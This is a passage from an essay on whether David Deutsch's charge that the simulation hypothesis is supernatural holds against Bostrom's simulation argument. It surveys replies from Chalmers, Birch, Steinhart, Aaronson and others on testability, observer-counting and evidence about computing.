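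Deutsch replied that the idea that we live in a simulation we can't get out of is not an empirical claim. He said it would become one if somebody claimed that we could access the computer's GPU, its graphics processor, and cause weird effects by doing some particular thing.

This answers Cowen only in part. Whether there is hardware underneath our world is a question of fact, even if no experiment can settle it. Testability alone would not make the hypothesis a good explanation by Deutsch's own standard, since a prophet's forecasts are also testable.

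### Attempts to make the hypothesis testable

Physicists have tried to derive observable consequences from the simulation hypothesis, but only by adding assumptions about the simulators. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage (2012) assumed that the simulators replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, as physicists do when they simulate the strong nuclear force. A cubic grid would limit the energy of particles and make some directions in space different from others. They calculated from the most energetic cosmic rays that the points could be no more than roughly 10⁻²⁷ metres apart. They suggested that such rays might also arrive in a pattern that reflected the grid.

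Their test applies only to simulators who compute all of physics on a regular grid that isn't too fine. That excludes Bostrom's simulators, who fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks.

Aaronson cares about the simulation hypothesis only when someone says that it has observable consequences. This is close to Deutsch's position on the GPU. None of the proposed consequences has impressed him so far. If spacetime had visible "pixels", for example, they would violate the symmetries of relativity, and he thinks physicists would have noticed long ago.

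He is equally unimpressed by attempts to refute the hypothesis. In 2017, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that these symmetries almost rule it out, because a grid of bits cannot reproduce them. Aaronson answered in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* that about 10¹²² qubits would be enough to describe the observable universe, according to current ideas about quantum gravity, so a large enough quantum computer could simulate it. He advised critics to blame the hypothesis "for being unfalsifiable rather than for being falsified". Hossenfelder replied under his post that she had not called such a simulation impossible. She meant that nobody knows how to do it, and that people who say we live in one should first show how.

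Aaronson also warns against confusing three questions: whether known methods can simulate known physics, whether any computer could simulate every physical process, and whether somebody outside our universe is simulating it. His example is a lecture by the physicist David Tong about particles that distinguish left from right. When physicists model such particles on a grid, unwanted mirror-image partners appear, however fine the grid. Tong presented this problem as a case against the simulation hypothesis but admitted that the claim was "clickbait", and he has helped develop ways around the problem. Even if it were unsolvable, it would rule out only one method of simulation.

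In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) estimated how much energy it would take to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a coarser Earth with just enough detail to match observations of high-energy neutrinos. In every case the required energy or power was either physically impossible or astronomically large. Vazza concluded that no universe with the same physics as ours could be simulating ours. Deutsch similarly told Patel that no computer could simulate the whole universe, because it would run out of memory and time.

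Vazza's calculation applies to simulators whose physics is like ours, as Bostrom assumes. But Bostrom's program could avoid most of the computation by calculating a neutrino detector's readings without simulating the neutrinos. Vazza also allows that a universe with very different physics could simulate ours. His result therefore does not apply to the Great Simulator, whose physics Deutsch says we could never know.

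Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, tried to rule out every simulation. They relied partly on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. They treated the final theory of physics as such a system and inferred that no algorithm can derive certain facts about the universe. A simulation is an algorithm, so they concluded that the universe can't be one.

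They argue against the idea that an ordinary computer runs our world, but they wrongly infer limits on what a computer can run from limits on what a system can prove. No algorithm can always tell whether one pattern in the Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton, will eventually lead to another, but a laptop can still run the game step by step. Rucker likewise describes ripples on water as a computation, although he thinks no theory of physics could settle every statement about their future.

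If some physical process were uncomputable, believers in the simulation hypothesis could still appeal to Aaronson's hypercomputers. Undecidability also would not create the kind of barrier Deutsch objects to. He told Patel that if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could write it into their equations and study its properties. They could not make some predictions, but they could still understand the world.

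### From the prisoners to people made of software

Deutsch's later statements seem to conflict with his 1997 argument that prisoners in a virtual-reality generator could learn about the world outside. In 2002 he said that people made of software would have no way to understand the physics of the outside world, and in 2021 he told Cowen much the same.

This is partly because people whose brains are part of the program would lack the chess player's first clue, a world too simple to contain a mind.

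People made of software could still find features in their own laws as odd as castling, because that clue does not depend on where the mind is. Deutsch also did not limit his doubt about self-contained worlds to those whose inhabitants have bodies elsewhere. If he still holds that doubt, it implies that people made of software should eventually meet something they can explain only by looking outside their world.

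The amounts of knowledge about the outside world are also more alike than they first appear. The chess player learns that the outside world allows objects complex enough to think, but not what those objects are made of. Deutsch made the same kind of inference when he conceded to Cowen that the outer physics must include at least ours. In 1997, though, he saw no fixed limit to what the prisoners might go on to discover.

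In the 2002 essay and his answer to Cowen, Deutsch neither mentioned the prisoners nor said he had changed his mind. He was probably answering different questions. In 1997 he asked whether jailers could keep a simulation secret for ever, and he doubted it. Later he considered a hypothesis in which the simulation is undetectable by definition, and he refused to take it seriously. The two views are consistent. But if he held both, the inhabitants' ignorance comes from assuming a perfect seal, and universality cannot guarantee it, although Deutsch suggested in 2002 that it did.

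Deutsch's tone changed from "So what?" to rejection "out of hand", but his conditions for reconsidering changed less. In 1997 he was willing to consider a planetarium that explained things better than simpler theories did, and in 2021 he still made an exception for a simulation with testable effects.

Deutsch's more recent interviews bear on the simulators. In *David Deutsch* (Naval, 2023), an interview with the investor Naval, he said that assuming a more powerful way of creating knowledge than the human one is equivalent to invoking the supernatural. Naval then criticised the idea of a "great programmer" whose laws of physics we could never comprehend, but Deutsch did not take up the example. In *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch said that aliens from Alpha Centauri might have computers with more speed and memory than ours, but that those computers could not compute anything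 ours can't unless quantum theory is wrong.

Beings in base reality might have different laws of physics, so what Deutsch said about alien computers need not apply to theirs. But his more general claim, that no way of creating knowledge is more powerful than ours, would mean that the simulators could not have ideas we are inherently unable to understand. Only the physics of their world would then be beyond our reach, because we would be inside the simulation and not because of any weakness in our minds.

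## Whether the charge reaches Bostrom's argument, and what defenders reply

Cowen and Rucker answered Deutsch by name, but neither set out to defend the simulation argument. Bostrom does not mention Deutsch in his 2003 paper or his 2025 FAQ. The philosopher David Chalmers, who broadly accepts the argument, names Deutsch in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, but only as a writer with some sympathy for "virtual realism", the view that virtual things are real. Bostrom and Chalmers were replying to other critics, but some of their replies also work against Deutsch. Those critics had objected that simulators are gods under another name, that nobody can test for them, or that simulated people could not trust their own evidence about computers.

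### Natural simulators

Bostrom himself compared the people running a simulation to gods. They would have created the world its inhabitants see, could watch everything in it, and could break its physical laws. He added that all of this could still be physical. If simulated civilisations ran simulations of their own, there would be a stack of worlds, and everyone outside base reality would be at the mercy of people at a deeper level. Bostrom imagined a "naturalistic theogony", an account of the gods' origins, that would study this hierarchy. Since nobody could be sure of living in base reality, even the people who lived there would have a reason to behave well, in case someone was judging them.

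In the FAQ, Bostrom calls the simulators "naturalistic entities", bound by the laws of nature at their own level and quite possibly finite. The simulation hypothesis neither implies nor excludes a traditional God, who might have created the simulators too. A post on the religion website Patheos compares such "cosmic engineers" to the Greek and Norse gods because there would probably be many of them, but denies that they are supernatural.

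In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), Chalmers called the hypothesis "a creation myth for the information age". He wrote that the creator need not be a god and might be a fairly ordinary being in "the next universe up" using the latest technology there. In *Reality+* (2022), he defines the hypothesis so that the simulation must have a designer. Chalmers says he used to think that a creator who was close to all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good was inconsistent with naturalism, but the idea of a simulation changed his mind. He remains an atheist because he thinks no possible being, including the God of Abraham, is worthy of worship.

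Deutsch could accept all this and keep his charge. He defines the supernatural as what nobody could ever explain, so a silicon computer could be supernatural and a ghost could be natural. It makes no difference what the simulators are made of or whether anyone should worship them. To answer him, a defender has to show that we could come to understand the simulators.

Bostrom says the simulators could make a window pop up telling us we live in a simulation, or could bring us up to their own level of reality. Those who run ancestor-simulations would also have a history much like ours, which we could use to begin explaining them. But he thinks simulators could easily stay hidden if they wanted to, and in 2003 he credited posthumans with an "unfathomable intellectual superiority". Deutsch would object to "unfathomable" even if the simulators had the same physics as ours, because he denies that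 any mind could have ideas we are inherently unable to understand. His charge therefore applies to simulators who are hidden for ever or beyond our comprehension, but the simulation hypothesis does not require them to be either.

Steinhart (2010), in *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument*, shows how a stack of natural simulators can lead to something Deutsch would certainly call supernatural. The philosopher Eric Steinhart describes Bostrom's argument as naturalistic and extends it in three steps:

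1. If our universe runs on a computer in a deeper universe, the same reasoning applies to the deeper universe. Any finite number of levels would be arbitrary, so there is no last one.
2. An endless series of finite computers still needs an explanation. Steinhart borrows this step from Leibniz, who imagined a geometry book copied for ever from earlier copies and pointed out that we could still ask why there were any such books. Steinhart's explanation is an infinitely powerful computer beneath the whole series, which he identifies with God.
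3. Mathematicians recognise larger infinities, so the series can continue through all of them. At its limit is a creator that, like the collection of all these infinities, is "beyond mathematical comprehension".

Steinhart finds the result closer to Neoplatonism than to Christian belief. In Neoplatonism, all reality flows down by degrees from an ineffable One. He also admits that he is suspicious of arguments that rely on infinite regress.

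The first step does not follow from Bostrom's argument. His formula always includes an unsimulated history, and the people in it would be wrong to conclude that they were simulated, however good their reasons. Bostrom also notes that each extra level requires more computing power from the people at the bottom, which is a reason to doubt that there are many levels. Someone can therefore believe that we are simulated without accepting enough levels to reach Steinhart's God.

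### Explanations and consequences

A better reply from defenders is that Deutsch is applying a test for explanations to something that isn't offered as one. The Inquisition's theory was meant to account for the motions of the planets, whereas Bostrom does not introduce simulators to account for anything we see. He says he starts from the assumption that the world is as we believe it to be, and tries to show that what we know about technology commits us to one of his three propositions. He contrasts this with the traditional sceptic, who asks how we can be certain that we are not being deceived.

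This also weakens the comparison with Zeus and Odin. Nobody can put Zeus into Bostrom's formula, because no known technology would produce large numbers of worlds ruled by Zeus. Bostrom considers a parallel argument that we live on a planet that an earlier civilisation made habitable and seeded with life. He points out that it would need its own premises, such as that earlier civilisations have had time to prepare a great many planets by now. So changing the hypothesis in Bostrom's argument requires new premises, unlike swapping one god for another in a myth.

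Deutsch believes in things nobody can see when a good theory implies them. In chapter 2 of *The Fabric of Reality*, he describes shining light through narrow slits onto a screen. Some places on the screen are bright when two slits are open but go dark when the experimenter opens two more. Something coming through the extra slits must be interfering with the light. The same pattern builds up when photons pass through one at a time, so the interference can't come from other photons that we can detect. Deutsch concludes that it comes from photons in parallel universes.

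The simulation explains no observation, unlike the parallel universes, which explain the dark places on the screen. Bostrom's premises about computing, if true, fit our experience equally well whether or not we are simulated.

That difference does not settle the matter, because a consequence of a good theory need not explain anything itself. Deutsch's ancient astronomer could not deny that distant lands have opposite seasons without spoiling the explanation of the seasons at home. But Deutsch can deny that simulators exist without spoiling any explanation. The physics of computing implies that somebody could build them, but none of our explanations implies that anybody does. If we had good reasons to think that civilisations survive and choose to run ancestor-simulations in huge numbers, Deutsch would have to accept that simulated people exist, though he could still deny that we are probably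 among them.

Some writers do use simulators to explain things, and Deutsch's test applies directly to their explanations. Steinhart suggests that our universe is finely tuned to produce complexity because its designers value complexity. Bostrom suggests that the hypothesis might offer an explanation to a very famous person who is astonished to be so special, since simulators might take more interest in such people. He also reports that some philosophers have used simulators to reconcile a good God with natural disasters. Believers used to blame the disasters on demons with free will, and these philosophers suggest blaming simulators with free will instead. Replacing the demons with simulators changes nothing else in the account, so the account is easy to vary.

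### Counting observers

To reject the simulation argument itself, Deutsch has to attack its premises. The most vulnerable is the indifference principle, under which a person's confidence in being simulated should match the fraction of similar observers who are. Deutsch does not think scientists should assign probabilities to theories. He points out that "the Sun is powered by nuclear fusion" is an explanation but "the Sun is not powered by nuclear fusion" is not, so whatever makes a theory valuable can't be divided between a theory and its negation the way probability is. But this objection mostly doesn't apply to Bostrom's principle, which assigns probabilities only to which observer one is, not to theories.

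Deutsch addresses that narrower question in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he discusses the simulation argument. He imagines that space has layers, like puff pastry, each with identical contents, and that London has a million layers while Oxford has one. If he woke in the dark and couldn't remember which city he was in, a million times as many copies of him would be waking in London, but he doesn't see that as a reason to bet on London. He also asks whether a person is more likely to be in one computer than another if it uses a million times as many electrons to store each bit. He concludes that counting copies is no guide to probability unless we have grounds for a particular way of counting, and he knows of no good argument for any way of counting simulations.

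Bostrom would bet on London, since almost all the copies who did so would win. He can also avoid the puzzle about copies, because his argument does not need the simulated people to be duplicates of anyone. They could have different lives and thoughts, like the people in his example who carry a stretch of junk DNA without knowing it. Chalmers supports a weak form of the principle with a similar case. If nine out of ten "zebras" in zoos are holograms, a visitor who sees one should be 90% confident that it is a hologram, even if it is real.

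Deutsch could respond that our knowledge of how zoos and inheritance work justifies treating a proportion as a probability in those cases. We have no comparable account of how anyone comes to be simulated or unsimulated. Defenders would say that we don't need one when we have no information about which we are. Philosophers have not resolved this disagreement, and Bostrom's step from the fraction of people who are simulated to how strongly we should believe that we are simulated depends on it.

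The counting is harder still if reality is infinite, because the fraction can then depend on the order in which things are counted. Half of the whole numbers are even when counted in the usual order, but only a third are when they are listed as two odd numbers, then one even, and so on. Bostrom proposes to fix the order by starting from the computer in base reality that ultimately runs our world. He would draw a sphere around it, find the fraction of relevant observers inside who are simulated, and see what value the fraction approaches as the sphere grows. This gives an answer whenever the fraction approaches a single value, but Bostrom chose the rule and no law of physics requires it.

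The Turing principle and Deutsch's view of the multiverse together commit him to the existence of simulations somewhere, but they don't determine what fraction of observers like us are simulated. It could be almost all or almost none.

### Forecasts about posthumans

Deutsch's second objection is to forecasting. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. People in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power or the internet, so they did not even think them improbable. Deutsch infers that nobody can give even a probability for an outcome that depends heavily on knowledge people have yet to create.

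Bostrom's estimates of computing power mostly avoid this objection, because he relies on mechanisms that scientists already understand and treats the result as a minimum. But whether civilisations survive, and what they will want to do with their computers, depends on future discoveries, including moral ones. Bostrom allows for this by leaving both questions open in his first two propositions. The objection applies only when he advises readers to divide their credence roughly evenly among all three propositions. Deutsch would say that not knowing what future people will discover gives us no reason to assign each proposition a probability of one third, or any other number.

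Chalmers makes the number even harder to find by adding possibilities that Bostrom left out or assumed to be false. For example, conscious simulated people might be impossible or require too many resources, or unsimulated civilisations might create even more unsimulated people, such as robots with experiences like ours. Chalmers concludes only that we should be highly confident that either we are simulated, or simulated people like us are impossible, or few unsimulated beings will create them.

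Deutsch can accept a conclusion of that form without believing in anything supernatural. He has even raised a point in favour of Bostrom's second proposition, by asking whether simulating our history in detail would be immoral, since it would recreate all the suffering. Bostrom had doubted that this would be immoral, since people tend to think humanity's existence is good.

### Evidence about computers

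Deutsch says that simulated people could never learn the physics of base reality. If so, it is hard to see how they could use what they know about computers to argue that they are simulated. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2013), in *On the 'simulation argument' and selective scepticism*, developed the best-known version of this objection. Birch argues that the following three claims cannot all be true:

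- **Good Evidence:** science gives us good evidence about the physical limits of computing.
- **Impoverished Evidence:** nothing we know favours being unsimulated over being simulated. We don't even have good evidence that we have two physically real hands.
- **Parity of Evidence:** our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computing.

Bostrom needs the first claim to show that posthumans could run vast numbers of simulations, and the second to apply the indifference principle. He must therefore deny the third. Birch finds it strange to trust physicists about planet-sized computers while doubting that one has hands.

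Bostrom answers a version of the objection that he credits to Fabien Besnard. If we are in a simulation, the third proposition is true. If we are not, the evidence about computing is accurate and the original argument works. Either way, at least one of the three propositions is true.

The answer depends on which version of the third proposition is used. In the FAQ, the proposition is that we are almost certainly living in a simulation, which fits the first case well enough. In the body of the 2003 paper, it is that almost all people like us are simulated, which doesn't follow from our being simulated. Birch had already made this point about an earlier version of the FAQ. Computing in base reality might be so difficult that simulating one person takes a computer the size of a galaxy. Simulated people would then be rare, and we would be among them.

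Birch also denies that the either-or argument establishes how confident we should be, and he adapts Bostrom's DNA example to show why. Suppose I hear that 60% of people carry a certain sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If I am a carrier, the real figure could be anything, so Birch sees no reason for me to be at least 60% confident that I am one.

Chalmers disagrees. He argues that if our evidence about computing is badly misleading, the most likely reason is that we are in a simulation. If it is not misleading, the original argument shows that we are probably in one, provided that nothing prevents simulations from being made in large numbers. Birch's example reveals a gap in this reasoning, because if most simulations misled their inhabitants, having accurate evidence would itself be a sign of being unsimulated. The gap matters less if simulated histories greatly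 outnumber real ones. Suppose there are 100 simulated histories for every real one, and only one in ten gives its inhabitants accurate evidence about the limits of computing. Among people with accurate evidence, those in simulations would still outnumber the rest by ten to one. Ancestor-simulations are also meant to resemble the simulators' own past, so many of them should reproduce the physics correctly.

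The argument therefore survives Birch's objection, but in a weaker form. It is no longer addressed only to people who trust science, since they must now take seriously the chance that their physics is wrong about base reality. Chalmers accepts that one can easily turn the argument into a case for scepticism about some scientific knowledge, and that simulations might need too much computing power.

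The physicist Max Tegmark makes a stronger claim, that we know essentially nothing about the computing resources of the universe outside. Chalmers replies that if our world can support simulations, any world that contains ours can too. But Birch points out that simulators could make powerful computers appear to exist by giving one observer the right experiences, without providing the computing power. On his account, a simulated person can be confident only that at least one posthuman civilisation could run at least one ancestor-simulation. Deutsch could cite this in support of his view that we could learn very little about the hardware. Birch's point does not refute Bostrom's either-or argument, however, because that argument does not depend on our knowing about the hardware if we are simulated.

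### Whether inquiry would stop

Deutsch thinks accepting the simulation hypothesis means giving up on explanation. Others have had similar worries. Current Affairs' *Unfortunately We Are Not Living in a “Simulation”* (2022) describes it as a "dangerous new religious belief" that gives people a reason to abandon the physical world and live online. *Are you praying to a videogame God* (2025) concludes that the hypothesis makes science "virtually irrelevant" to the ultimate questions of philosophy and theology.

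Bostrom says that most of our beliefs would need only slight revision if we concluded that we were simulated, and that our best guide to how the simulators set up our world is "the standard empirical study of the universe we see". He attributes reported glitches in the simulation to hallucination, faulty memory or fraud, and says these would be the most likely causes even if we were simulated. Deutsch would presumably give the same explanation.

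Chalmers argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that most of our beliefs would be true in a perfect simulation. He had earlier compared discovering that we live in one to the discovery of quantum mechanics, which taught physicists something surprising about what chairs are made of without leading anyone to conclude that chairs don't exist. If we are simulated, chairs are made of bits, and we can go on studying them as before. Deutsch made a similar point in 1997 about Johnson's rock, which needs the same explanation whether or not someone calls it a dream-rock.

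So chemistry, biology and most of physics would carry on. Deutsch sees the danger in questions about why the laws of physics are as they are, because a believer could answer that the simulators chose them. Bostrom's argument neither supports that answer nor rules it out.

Bostrom does agree with the philosopher Preston Greene that if an experiment could show whether we are simulated, we should probably not do it. Simulators who wanted to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop might lose interest in people who had discovered they were simulated, and shut the program down. Bostrom thinks such an experiment would be very hard to design, and he exempts philosophical arguments because simulated and unsimulated people would both pursue them. Still, based on a guess about what the simulators want, he advises against the kind of test that Deutsch told Cowen would turn the hypothesis into an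 empirical claim.
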